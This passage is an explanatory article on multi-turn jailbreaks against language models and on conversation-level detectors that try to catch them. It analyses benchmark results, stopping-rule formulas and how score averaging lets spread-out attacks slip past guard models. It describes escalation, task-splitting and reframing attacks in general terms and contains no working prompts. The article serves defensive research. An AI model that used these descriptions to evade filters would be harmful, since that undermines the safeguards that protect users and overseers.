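# Why attacks spread over a conversation are hard to detect

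## What a multi-turn attack is and why message-by-message filters miss it

In a multi-turn attack, someone spreads a request for forbidden help from a language model over several messages so that no single message looks forbidden. Developers train language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for working instructions for a weapon. A jailbreak is any input, or series of inputs, that gets a model to help where it should have refused. Much early jailbreak research dealt with single prompts. Newer attacks use the whole conversation, and defences that inspect one message at a time have trouble detecting them.

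A conversation is made up of turns, each consisting of a user message and the model's reply. With each new message, the model also receives the earlier turns, called the conversation history, so a user can ask for a shorter version of "the second one" and get a sensible answer. An attacker relies on the same history, because a message of five harmless words can ask for something quite specific if earlier turns supply the rest.

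Descriptions of these attacks share a few patterns. In gradual escalation, the user opens with an innocent subject and moves toward the forbidden one in small steps, each only slightly beyond the last reply. The best-known example is Crescendo, which *TwinGate* (2026) describes as a precursor of later multi-turn strategies. In splitting, the user breaks a forbidden task into parts that each look like an ordinary technical question, and assembles the answers outside the conversation. A user may also repeat a refused request, presenting it as fiction, as research or under some claimed authority, until one version gets through. *TRACE* (2026) includes a safety instruction that tells the model to check whether a request it refused earlier has come back in a different form. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, add collecting facts about a person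 piece by piece and planting misleading instructions early in the history. They leave open whether annotators could reliably tell all these types apart, and real attacks can mix them.

Companies that deploy a model usually put further checks around it. Often the check is a guard model, a language model trained or prompted to classify messages and replies as safe or unsafe. A stateless filter judges each message or reply without using earlier turns. A conversation-level detector bases its verdict on the conversation so far, so it has to carry information from one turn to the next. This information is its state, which can be a running score, a summary, a vector of numbers or the full text. For example, the detector in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) assigns each dialogue one likelihood of being a jailbreak, and the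 operator sets a single threshold for raising an alarm.

Whether a guard model counts as stateless depends partly on how its operator uses it. *DeepContext* (2026) describes two current guard models, Llama Guard 4 and Granite Guardian 3.3, as good at classifying single interactions but unable to connect a harmless-looking opening with a later step. Mishra and colleagues point out that the Llama Guard family accepts a multi-turn chat format, so an operator can give it the whole transcript. Access to the history can help a great deal, but it doesn't guarantee detection. When they gave whole transcripts to a small version, Llama Guard 3-1B, it separated synthetic attacks from harmless conversations almost perfectly, but its ROC-AUC on attacks written by people was only 0.695. (ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless conversation; 0.5 is guessing.)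 Another guard, Qwen3Guard, stayed at 0.997, although the attacks and the harmless conversations in that test came from different collections, which may have made them easier to tell apart.

### When every turn passes

Mishra and colleagues give the failure a formal definition. Write a conversation as a sequence of turns $S = (t_1, \dots, t_n)$, where each turn $t_i = (u_i, r_i)$ pairs a user message with a reply. A stateless filter is a function $g$ that gives each turn a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $\tau$. Let $y(S) = 1$ if the conversation as a whole breaks the policy. The filter fails in the relevant way when

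$$y(S) = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \max_i g(t_i) < \tau.$$

Every turn passes the message-level filter, but the conversation as a whole is still a violation. The definition also requires that some score $G(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, computed with the history, reach its own threshold $\theta$ at some turn. A function that always returns 1 would satisfy this, so the requirement is only meaningful if $G$ also stays below $\theta$ on harmless conversations. The definition doesn't state this second requirement, but most of the practical work goes into meeting it.

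The definition is relative to the filter $g$. The same conversation can get past one filter but be caught by a better one, so a conversation is undetectable turn by turn only with respect to a particular filter.

The following scores are invented. The per-turn threshold $\tau$ is 0.5 and the conversation threshold $\theta$ is 0.6. One user is an attacker who splits a task into parts, and the other is a student writing about the same subject.

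| Turn | What the attacker asks for | Attack, turn alone | Attack, with history | Student, turn alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | General background | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | More detail | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | First part of the task | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Second part | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 5 | Last missing part | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The stateless filter lets all five attack turns through. The history-based score crosses its threshold at turn 4, one turn before the user has everything needed. (That last point, the first turn at which delivering the reply would give the user enough to carry out the harmful aim, is the harm-enabling turn, which Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, try to locate.)

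Lowering $\tau$ would not help here. The attack's highest turn score is 0.35 and the student's is 0.40, so any threshold low enough to flag the attacker also flags the student. *TwinGate* cites benchmark results consistent with this, in which stateless checks missed intent that attackers had spread across harmless-looking messages and also over-flagged legitimate requests with many steps.

### How real filters do

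*SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested four open-weight guard models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 10,075 dialogues in English and Chinese. Each guard received one turn at a time, and a dialogue counted as flagged if the guard flagged any turn. Recall, the share of attacks flagged, ranged from 8.7% to 62.7% on the SafeDialBench benchmark and from 5.6% to 58.3% on the SafeMTData benchmark. The guards rarely flagged harmless conversations, with false positive rates between 0.2% and 7.6%.

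These results are poor, but not every missed attack meets the formal condition. The paper promotes a rival detector and tested the guards at their default settings without calibration, which matters for at least one of them. ShieldGemma-2B caught only 9.5% of the English SafeDialBench attacks, yet its ROC-AUC there was 0.901, which suggests that its turn scores ranked the dialogues quite well but its alarm threshold was too high. (The ROC-AUC figures need some care because, on SafeMTData, two of the guards have values lower than their own recall and false positive rate would allow. The paper presumably computed them from something other than the verdicts.) The labels also make the misses harder to interpret. SafeDialBench counts a dialogue as an attack only if one of the assistant's replies broke the rules, so some misses may be ordinary failures to recognize a single bad reply. SafeMTData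 counts every attempted attack, including those that ended in a refusal, where a filter that looks at single turns may have had nothing harmful to find.

Another comparison in the same paper comes closer to isolating the effect of spreading an attack over several turns. The paper's system uses fixed rules, some covering a single turn and others linking two consecutive turns. Adding the linking rules caught another 172 of 2,005 attacks in the English SafeDialBench, 184 of 1,680 in SafeMTData, and 25 of 1,981 in the Chinese SafeDialBench, with 14, 5 and 1 more false alarms respectively. This suggests that detection depended on the link between turns for roughly one attack in ten in the first two test sets and about one in eighty in the third. The true share is probably larger, because the single-turn rules could already use facts from earlier in the dialogue.

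### How often the attacks succeed against the models themselves

A missed attack would matter less if the model reliably refused anyway. The study that did most to cast doubt on this is *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, August 2024). The researchers, most of them at the data company Scale AI, hired experienced red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red teamers attacked four defences that change how a model behaves, each applied to the same small model, Llama 3 8B. They tried to elicit 240 harmful behaviours taken from HarmBench, a standard test collection. Up to three red teamers worked on each behaviour, independently and for 30 minutes each, through an ordinary chat interface. An attempt counted as a success only if a human reviewer and a second language model both judged the reply harmful.

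The abstract reports success rates of over 70% against defences with single-digit rates on automated single-turn attacks, but the detailed results are more mixed. Against the defence LAT, the red teamers succeeded on 75.4% of the behaviours, while no single automated attack exceeded 5.8%. Against CYGNET they succeeded on 70.4%, compared with 0% for automated attacks, though the 0% comes from CYGNET's own developers and possibly from a different set-up. Against DERTA they reached 87.9%, but six automated attacks combined had already reached 68.3%. Against RR they reached 51.7%, compared with 8.3% for the automated attacks combined. Successful attacks took 12.6 to 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence.

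The Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset contains 537 successful conversations and 2,912 prompts, about five per conversation, and later work on detection uses it often. It is weaker evidence than *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) suggests in presenting it as a demonstration that skilled people exploit the coherence of a conversation in ways that single-turn automation does not reproduce. People differ from scripts in many respects besides the number of turns, and the study had no group of red teamers limited to one message. More than 91% of the successes on HarmBench took more than one turn, but some of the advantage may come from having more tries. The dataset also contains no failed attempts. The researchers switched on no guard models, so the success rates describe the defended models and not a filter around them.

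The problem also affects newer and much larger models, though unevenly. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports a test of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Both authors work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and so has a commercial interest in the finding. They sent 30,090 single prompts, 2,006 to each model, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that obtain the forbidden help, ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The table shows seven of the models, with single-turn values for Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite calculated from the differences given in the report.

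| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

All three Amazon models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of the whole group, so more turns do not always make a model easier to break. Conley and Chang do not explain this reversal. Their two tests used different attack material, so part of the gap, in either direction, may reflect the prompts rather than the number of turns. Results also varied a lot with model settings. The rate for Grok 4.1 Fast was 88.30% with reasoning mode off and 43.47% with it on.

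The attacks fell into five families, including escalation, splitting and reframing after a refusal. Their average success rates were fairly close, from 20.04% for escalation to 29.89% for role-play. Within each family, however, success rates differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points between the most and least exposed models. How well an attack works seems to depend much more on the model than on the family of attack.

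Cisco tested the models without the filters that a finished product would have. Chang addressed this in Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*: "Guardrails attenuate risk but do not eliminate it." The report does not measure how much filters reduce the risk.

### Three difficulties for a detector

The natural response is a check that uses the conversation history, but building one raises three difficulties. One is keeping state: the score $G$ depends on earlier turns, so the builder has to decide what information the detector keeps. This is hard because a detail that looked trivial at turn 2 may make turn 9 dangerous.

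The history also grows with every turn, and in a long conversation the few turns that matter can sit among dozens of irrelevant ones.

Harmless conversations can also look the same as attacks. The student in the table asks about the same subject as the attacker, in much the same order, and a security engineer may have good reason to go through an attack step by step. A defence that reacts to the subject alone soon becomes useless to such people. One red teamer in the 2024 study complained that the RR defence could turn the reply to a question as simple as what doctors do into gibberish, because the answer would eventually mention disease.

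## Deciding at which turn to intervene

A detector in a live chat must decide at every turn whether to let the next reply go out, without the finished transcript that a researcher can use to judge whether a conversation was an attack. If it waits until the pattern is unmistakable, the user may already have the forbidden material, and a delivered reply can't be taken back. Intervening at the first faint sign cuts off people whose harmless questions started the same way.

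Recall does not capture this difference. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) measured it for coding agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks step by step. One tested guardrail, a set of 847 text patterns, flagged 86% of the runs in which an agent broke its rules. But more than three quarters of its alarms came before the agent had done anything wrong, and its timing was statistically no better than chance. For chat, *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, recommends testing when monitors intervene and how stable their decisions are as the conversation continues.

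### Intervention as a stopping problem

Shen and colleagues built a detector, TurnGate, around the question of timing. At turn $t$ it reads everything the user has received so far, the new question $q_t$, and the reply $\tilde r_t$ that the model proposes to send:

$$x_t = (q_1, r_1, \dots, q_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, q_t, \tilde r_t).$$

The sufficiency test $\mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g)$ equals 1 if all this material together would be enough to carry out the harmful aim $g$, and 0 otherwise. The harm-enabling turn is the first turn at which the test gives 1:

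$$t^* = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\}.$$

If a conversation never reaches that point, as with every harmless one, $t^* = \infty$. At each turn the detector passes or blocks the reply, and $\eta$ is the turn of its first block. The detector doesn't know $g$, so in use it can't run the sufficiency test and has to estimate from the conversation alone whether the next reply would meet it.

Mathematicians call this a stopping problem: an observer watches a process unfold and picks one moment to act. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *TurnGate*, the project page for the paper, put the costs of a bad moment into one objective, which the detector should make as large as possible on average:

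$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{ben}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{benign}} + u_{\text{hit}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{timely}} - c_{\text{fp}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{FP}} - c_{\text{miss}}\mathbf{1}_{\text{miss}} - c_{\text{early}}(1-\phi)\mathbf{1}_{\text{early}}\big].$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the case in its subscript occurs and 0 otherwise. The detector's score rises by $u_{\text{ben}}$ for leaving a harmless conversation alone and by $u_{\text{hit}}$ for blocking exactly at $t^*$. It falls by $c_{\text{fp}}$ for blocking a harmless conversation and by $c_{\text{miss}}$ for letting the harm-enabling reply through. Blocking an attack too early lowers the score by up to $c_{\text{early}}$, but this penalty is reduced by a credit $\phi$ between 0 and 1 that grows as the block gets closer to $t^*$.

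A simplified case shows how the costs drive the decision. Suppose the detector thinks that with probability $p$ this reply would complete an attack, and that otherwise the conversation is harmless. Leaving the two rewards aside, passing has an expected cost of $p\,c_{\text{miss}}$ and blocking one of $(1-p)\,c_{\text{fp}}$, so blocking is better when

$$p > \frac{c_{\text{fp}}}{c_{\text{fp}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

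If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the detector should block whenever $p$ exceeds 10%. Waiting another turn usually improves the estimate of $p$ and does no damage before $t^*$, but $t^*$ isn't known in advance.

Shen and colleagues score early blocks by three rules. The strict rule, $\phi_1$, gives credit only for a block at exactly $t^*$. The linear rule gives an early block $\phi_2 = \eta/t^*$, and the squared rule gives it $\phi_3 = (\eta/t^*)^2$. For an attack whose harm-enabling turn is 6, the scores are:

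| First block | Strict rule | Linear rule | Squared rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Turn 5 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Turn 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn 7, or never | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A block at turn 7 scores zero because the sixth reply has already given the attacker what they need. The strict rule also gives zero to a block at turn 5, even though that block keeps the attacker from getting the last piece. The rule therefore measures how precisely a detector finds the right turn rather than how often it prevents harm.

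By contrast, Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, treat earlier alarms as better. They measure the lead, which is the number of turns between the alarm and the first reply that a majority of three safety classifiers flag as harmful. In the example above, if that reply came at turn 6, an alarm at turn 3 would have a lead of 3 and beat an alarm at turn 5. They also report false positives, so a detector can't score well just by raising the alarm at once. Their own detector had an average lead of 1.06 to 1.20 turns on three benchmarks, with false positive rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for an alarm before the first bad step, but full credit for one up to three steps after it. That makes some sense for an agent whose damage builds up over many steps, but in a chat, the user would usually have all the harmful content by three turns after the first bad reply.

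Early blocks are penalized even when the user is an attacker, because a detector that blocks at turn 3 will also block harmless users whose questions started the same way. The false positive rate already counts those users if the test contains enough harmless conversations with similar openings. The penalty is a safeguard for tests that contain too few. An operator who mainly wants to keep dangerous material from getting out could reasonably count exact and early blocks together.

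Yan and colleagues borrow their stopping rule from statistics. CUSUM, a method from 1954, keeps a running total

$$G_t = \max(0,\; G_{t-1} + \Lambda_t - \kappa),$$

where $\Lambda_t$ is the current turn's risk score on a logarithmic scale and $\kappa$ is its average in harmless conversations. Ordinary turns leave the total near zero, a run of slightly suspicious ones pushes it up, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set level. CUSUM has a proof behind it: for a given rate of false alarms, it minimizes the delay in noticing a change. The proof assumes independent observations, however, which turns in a conversation are not. A short delay is also no comfort if it runs past the harm-enabling turn.

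### Reading the reply before the user does

The sufficiency test includes the proposed reply because the user's questions only partly determine what the user learns. The same question may lead to a refusal, a few generalities or the one missing detail, and a model may include that detail unasked. A query-only monitor checks the user's questions without the replies, so it has to predict what the model will say. TurnGate is reply-aware, meaning that its detector reads the model's full answer together with the history before the user sees any of it.

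The user therefore can't watch the answer appear word by word, and the operator pays for some replies that nobody receives. The check also adds a delay at every turn, which Shen and colleagues call negligible for a detector as small as theirs.

Some defences avoid the wait. *THRD* (2026) describes one that rates each reply after sending it, so a bad rating raises the risk score at the next turn. The reasoning is that a single partly helpful reply rarely completes a violation. This is true of earlier replies but not of the one at the harm-enabling turn, which matters most. In the example above, a warning based on the sixth reply would take effect only at turn 7, unless the defence's separate check on the conversation history had been triggered earlier.

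*Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) presents a monitor that acts before the model has written anything. It can do nothing, add a mild safety note, probe the user's intent, shape the content of the answer, steer the conversation elsewhere or have the model refuse. The milder options make early intervention less disruptive, since a harmless user can answer a clarifying question and carry on. Shen and colleagues used only pass and block because having two options makes timing easier to measure, and they name redaction and clarifying questions as possible extensions.

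A middle course is to check the reply while the model is writing it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., Anthropic, 2026) does this with a classifier that reads the reply in batches, each in the context of the conversation. Anthropic's previous system checked prompts and replies separately, and attackers got past it by having the model answer in a code or metaphor that looked innocent without the question. Red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, about half the rate. That estimate is rough because it rests on only two findings, where the old rate would have produced about four. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run. Since both systems read the replies, the comparison supports reading a reply in context but can't show how much a detector loses by not reading it at all.

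In at least one setting, monitoring only the user's inputs seems to be enough. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) deals with users who build a hateful picture story from panels that each look innocent. A monitor that read all the user's inputs before each new image had high recall and very few false positives. The user supplies the hateful storyline, so the inputs contain most of what the monitor needs. When users seek technical information instead, that information is missing from their inputs.

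### How Shen and colleagues built the dataset

Training a detector on timing requires conversations labeled with the turn at which harm becomes possible. The Multi-Turn Intent Dataset provides these for chemistry and cybersecurity. Shen and colleagues started with WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts, and used GPT-5.2 to sort the prompts by subject. They kept 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts in each field. An automated attacker called CKA-Agent then pursued each harmful prompt as a goal. It chose each question based on the earlier replies and, when a route failed, went back and tried another.

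After every turn, a judge model assessed whether the attacker had enough, and the dialogue ended at the first turn where the answer was yes. The same process produced the harmless dialogues, in which the user pursues a legitimate question until it is fully answered. These serve as benign hard negatives, harmless conversations chosen because they share the vocabulary or shape of an attack. In one, the user asks about the sociology of drug trafficking.

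The dataset has 20 dialogues for each of the 800 prompts, 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless in total. Graph-COM's public code release, *TurnGate*, includes all of them. The researchers split the data by starting prompt, so no training prompt appears in the test set. The test set is 15% of the total, so it has 1,200 harmful dialogues but only 60 distinct harmful aims. Every attack in the dataset succeeds and ends at its harm-enabling turn, so a miss in this test means that the detector let the last reply through.

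TurnGate is a version of Qwen3-4B, a small language model with 4 billion parameters. Shen and colleagues first trained it on the correct decision for each turn, giving more weight to turns where a mistake is more serious. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model based on rewards and penalties for its decisions. They took these rewards and penalties from the objective above.

### How precisely TurnGate finds the turn

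The table compares TurnGate with some of the alternatives on the same test dialogues. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of harmless dialogues left alone and the average credit on attacks under the linear rule. Shen and colleagues call it F1, but it isn't calculated from precision and recall, so it isn't comparable with F1 scores from other studies.

| Detector | Harmless dialogues blocked | Attacks blocked at the exact turn | Attacks blocked early | Attacks missed | Combined score |
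|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 99.8% | 0.005 |
| GPT-5.2, reads questions only | 35.2% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 0.516 |
| GPT-5.2, reads questions and replies | 17.4% | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 0.288 |
| Qwen3-4B, whole-conversation labels | 39.1% | 28.2% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 0.568 |
| Qwen3-4B, turn labels, equal weights | 7.0% | 16.3% | 9.8% | 73.8% | 0.361 |
| Qwen3-4B, turn labels, weighted by cost | 16.0% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 0.610 |
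| TurnGate | 16.6% | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 0.699 |

TurnGate has the best combined score, and it stopped 82.3% of the attacks in time, counting early blocks. Judging from the scores, the average early block came about two turns before the harm-enabling turn, when the dialogue was a little under halfway to it. TurnGate also blocked one in six harmless dialogues. These dialogues were deliberately difficult, so the rate in ordinary traffic should be lower, but attacks are also much rarer there, so many of the blocks could still be false alarms.

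Llama Guard passed nearly everything, although it received the conversation history and the proposed reply. The attacker had chosen questions that got past GPT-5.2's safety training, so probably few of the replies looked harmful by themselves.

The detector trained on whole-conversation labels failed in the opposite direction. Its labels marked an attack from the first message, including the innocent opening, so it missed very little but blocked far too soon. Shen and colleagues conclude that precise intervention requires labels for the exact turn. With equal weights, however, turn labels gave a combined score of only 0.361, against 0.568 for whole-conversation labels, which contradicts their claim that the whole-conversation detector did worse than the turn-level ones "across the board". Each attack has one turn to block and several to pass, so a model that treats all turns alike probably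 learns to pass. Turn labels helped only once training gave serious mistakes more weight.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, then reduced TurnGate's miss rate by 20.2 percentage points. Of these, 7.1 points became exact hits and 13.1 became early blocks, while false positives hardly changed. This stage made TurnGate more likely to block attacks, but improved its timing less.

The table doesn't show how much reading the reply itself helps. Shen and colleagues attribute the question-only monitor's poor trade-off to the fact that it can't see replies. But GPT-5.2 missed 78.7% of attacks when it could read replies and only 41.2% when it couldn't. The two monitors also had different instructions. The question-only monitor had to judge whether the requests together led toward a malicious goal, while the other had to judge whether the reply produced harmful content, which suits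 these attacks badly. When Qwen3-4B was used for both monitors, the one that read replies did better, with a combined score of 0.330 against 0.216. A fair test would train TurnGate a second time on the questions alone, but the paper doesn't include that experiment.

The paper's example attack doesn't help much either. In a three-turn conversation about a phishing site, the question-only monitor blocks too early, two others miss the attack, and TurnGate blocks at the right turn. But by then the user has openly said what the site is for, and a good filter could have caught that message without seeing the reply or the earlier turns.

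### Against an attacker who adapts

The main test uses fixed dialogues, but a real attacker would notice a block and change course. Shen and colleagues therefore also let CKA-Agent act as such an adaptive attacker against a live model protected by TurnGate. The attack success rate was 26% with the smallest budget, five attempts per goal, and nearly 68% with the largest, 25 attempts. TurnGate makes attacks more laborious, but a patient attacker still reaches most goals. The next best defence reported at the largest budget, a monitor that first infers the user's intention, had an attack success rate of about 77%, and Qwen3Guard did hardly better than no defence.

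CKA-Agent had also generated TurnGate's training data, so its attacks should resemble those TurnGate was trained on. TurnGate still lowered the success rate of a different automated attacker, though by less. It also worked with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model not used in its training. On harmful requests from three other benchmarks, it lowered the success rate in 10 of 12 categories. One category with no improvement was malware and hacking, which is surprising because half of TurnGate's training data came from cybersecurity.

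The clearest sign of trouble appears when the subject changes. Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on one field and tested it on the other:

| Training field | Test field | Harmless dialogues blocked | Exact turn | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7.1% | 39.9% | 20.8% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 13.7% | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 2.6% | 42.0% | 11.8% |
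| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26.1% | 32.8% | 41.2% |

They call the loss moderate. That is defensible for the combined score, which fell from 0.745 to 0.543 on cybersecurity and from 0.795 to 0.578 on chemistry, but the separate error rates look worse. Misses more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, and the detector trained on cybersecurity blocked ten times as many harmless chemistry dialogues as the one trained on chemistry. TurnGate still did better than the untrained monitors in both directions, so some of what it learns transfers. But each version trained on a single field also blocked fewer harmless dialogues in that field than the version trained on both, which blocked 16.6%. Part of the skill may be knowing what harmless talk looks like in one field.

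### Can anyone label the harm-enabling turn?

All these figures depend on the label $t^*$, which a language model assigned. This model, the judge, graded answers on a four-step scale of refusal, too vague to be useful, partial success and full success. Changing the boundary between partial and full success can change which turn is labeled as harm-enabling. The judge's printed instructions also have places for the harmful aim and the response, but not for the earlier turns. Either the system included the accumulated answers in the response, or the judge received less than the definition requires.

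Shen and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, check that the dialogue was sufficient at the labelled turn and insufficient one turn before, and they resolved the disagreements. They don't report how many disagreements there were, or any check by human experts, which matters because two models may agree on the same mistake.

Research gives some reason to worry that model judges will misplace the harm-enabling turn. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared automated verdicts on 596 responses with the majority view of three human annotators. Three general-purpose models used as judges found only 6%, 17% and 65% of the responses that the annotators considered harmful. Such judges would often place the turn too late, although these were small models with untuned instructions, and larger ones may do much better. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that model judges overrate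 replies that promise a step-by-step guide but contain nothing, which would place the turn too early. Many attacks in this dataset seem to last only about four turns, so a label that is off by one can easily turn an exact hit into an early block or a miss.

People can agree on such a moment when the event is distinct. In Felicia and colleagues' dataset of coding agents, annotators with a background in security marked the step at which an agent first broke its rules. Their agreement was 0.82 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A forbidden action either happens at a given step or doesn't, and the researchers had generated each run with a planned point of departure. But having enough information is a matter of degree and depends on who is asking. A trained chemist may need only the last of six answers, while a beginner may not be able to use all six.

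Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the point of sufficiency can vary with the attacker's prior knowledge and the choice of judge, and they describe their labels as estimates. For some dialogues, a range of turns would be a more accurate label than a single turn, and a detector that blocked anywhere in that range would deserve full credit.

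## Choosing what to remember from earlier turns

A detector's state can be as small as a single number or as large as the whole conversation, and the designer has to decide what to keep in it before knowing which details will matter.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested a detector called JDPI twice on the same conversations, once with each user message alone and once with all the user's messages so far. One flagged message was enough to flag a conversation. Without the history, JDPI missed 6.34% of the harmful conversations and flagged 51.22% of the harmless ones. With it, JDPI missed 4.23% and flagged 21.95%. These percentages fit a small test of 142 harmful and 82 harmless conversations. If those were the numbers, the history prevented 24 false alarms but only 3 misses. So memory can help harmless users at least as much as it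 helps catch attackers, because an odd message often makes sense given the earlier ones. History doesn't help every detector, though, since a second classifier in the same test flagged every conversation with or without it.

The main options differ in what they lose:

| State | What it keeps | What it loses | What the loss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | How suspicious the turns have been | What the user asked about | Five parts of one task can look the same as five unrelated doubtful questions |
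| Rule flags | Whether certain listed events have happened | Any event that nobody listed | New tactics and unusual wording get through |
| Written summary | The main points, in words | Details that seemed unimportant at the time | A later request may depend on one of those details |
| Learned vector | Features that were useful in training | Other features, and the exact wording | Unfamiliar attacks may get through, and nobody can easily check why |
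| Full text | Everything | Nothing | The text takes longer to read as it grows, and the important turns are harder to pick out |

A human reviewer can read a written summary, but if a language model writes it, an attacker can try to influence what it includes. A related method, Defensive M2S by Kim and colleagues (2026), compresses the whole conversation into one message and gives that to a guard model. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, reports that Defensive M2S reached 93.8% recall while cutting the text to be processed by 94.6%. This suggests that a detector can do without much of the original text, although the method shortens the conversation itself rather than relying on notes made along the way.

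SafeDream, the early-warning detector built by Yan and colleagues, uses a learned vector. At each turn it runs the conversation so far through a language model with 7 billion parameters, takes 3,584 numbers from one of the model's inner layers, and reduces them to 69. Five measure how far the model's internal state points in directions that earlier research had linked to refusing requests, and training determines the other 64. A small network turns the 69 numbers into a risk score. The choice of what goes into the vector matters a lot. Without the five fixed directions, F1 fell from 0.891 to 0.740 and the false positive rate rose from 7.9% to 15.5%. The vector is also tied to one model, because the best layer to read differs between models. SafeDream still has to reread the whole conversation to compute the vector, while recurrent detectors only update the one from the previous turn.

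### Why an average misses persistence

A running score is the easiest state to store, but there are many ways to combine the turn scores into one number. Corll examines how to combine them in a proxy, a program that sits between an application and a language model and can block requests. The aim is to check requests without using a second language model. Each user message gets a score between 0 and 1 based on text patterns, and the proxy blocks the request when the combined score reaches 0.7.

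An obvious way to combine the scores is a weighted average in which later turns count more. With turn scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and positive weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, the average is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Suppose every turn has the same score $s$. Then $s$ comes out of the sum and the weights cancel:

$$C = \frac{s\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i} = s.$$

When every message has the same score, the average doesn't depend on the number of turns, so twenty messages scoring 0.5 produce the same result as two. The proof extends to unequal scores, because if every $s_i$ is below a threshold $\tau$, then $\sum_i w_i s_i < \tau \sum_i w_i$, so $C < \tau$. An average therefore misses every attack that gets past a stateless filter with the same threshold. Of nine attacks that Corll wrote by hand, five matched a pattern at every user turn and still averaged between 0.3 and 0.5.

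Corll overstates the case by claiming that an otherwise clean conversation with a single turn of 0.5 also averages 0.5. The weights rise evenly from 1 for the first turn to 2 for the last, so a four-turn conversation with a single 0.5 at the end averages only 0.17. The average does rise with the share of suspicious turns, so an operator could give it a lower threshold than the one for single messages. Even then, it couldn't distinguish two suspicious turns in a row from twenty.

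Corll's alternative starts from the highest turn score and adds to it:

$$\text{score} = \min\big(1,\; \max_i s_i + 0.45\,m + d + b\big).$$

Here $m$ is the share of messages that matched any pattern. The term $d$ adds 0.15 for each category of pattern beyond the first, and $b$ is a bonus for rising scores or for sending nearly the same message again and again. For four turns of 0.5 in one category, without bonuses, the result is

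$$0.5 + 0.45 \times 1 + 0 + 0 = 0.95,$$

well above the threshold of 0.7, while the average stays at 0.5.

This catches the attack, but the score still doesn't grow with the number of turns. The share $m$ is an average of ones and zeros, so the same proof applies to it. Two turns or forty turns that each score 0.5 also give 0.95. When every message matches, the formula has the same effect as lowering the threshold on the highest turn score from 0.7 to 0.25.

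On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, Corll reports 90.8% recall with a false positive rate of 1.20%. The false positive rate is meaningful because nearly all the harmless conversations came from real ChatGPT users. The recall is much weaker evidence because Corll assembled 579 of the attacks by stringing together suspicious sentences from a collection of single prompts, sorted into the categories that the patterns look for. This tests the arithmetic for combining matches more than the ability to recognize an attack. Corll also states that the results come from a fifth of the data, held out from tuning, but the test set is as large as the whole collection described, and the tuning chart has the same numbers of attacks and harmless conversations.

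The formula had 0% recall on SafeMTData and on a second set of attacks, which use gradual escalation or social pressure in innocent language. Corll excludes these attacks from the main results as a different kind of problem. They are the central case for a defender, because the patterns score every turn at zero and the scores won't raise an alarm however they are added up.

### Dilution and drift

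Dividing by the length of the conversation causes another problem, even when the patterns work. Take four matches of 0.5 in a conversation of 40 turns:

$$0.5 + 0.45 \times \tfrac{4}{40} = 0.545.$$

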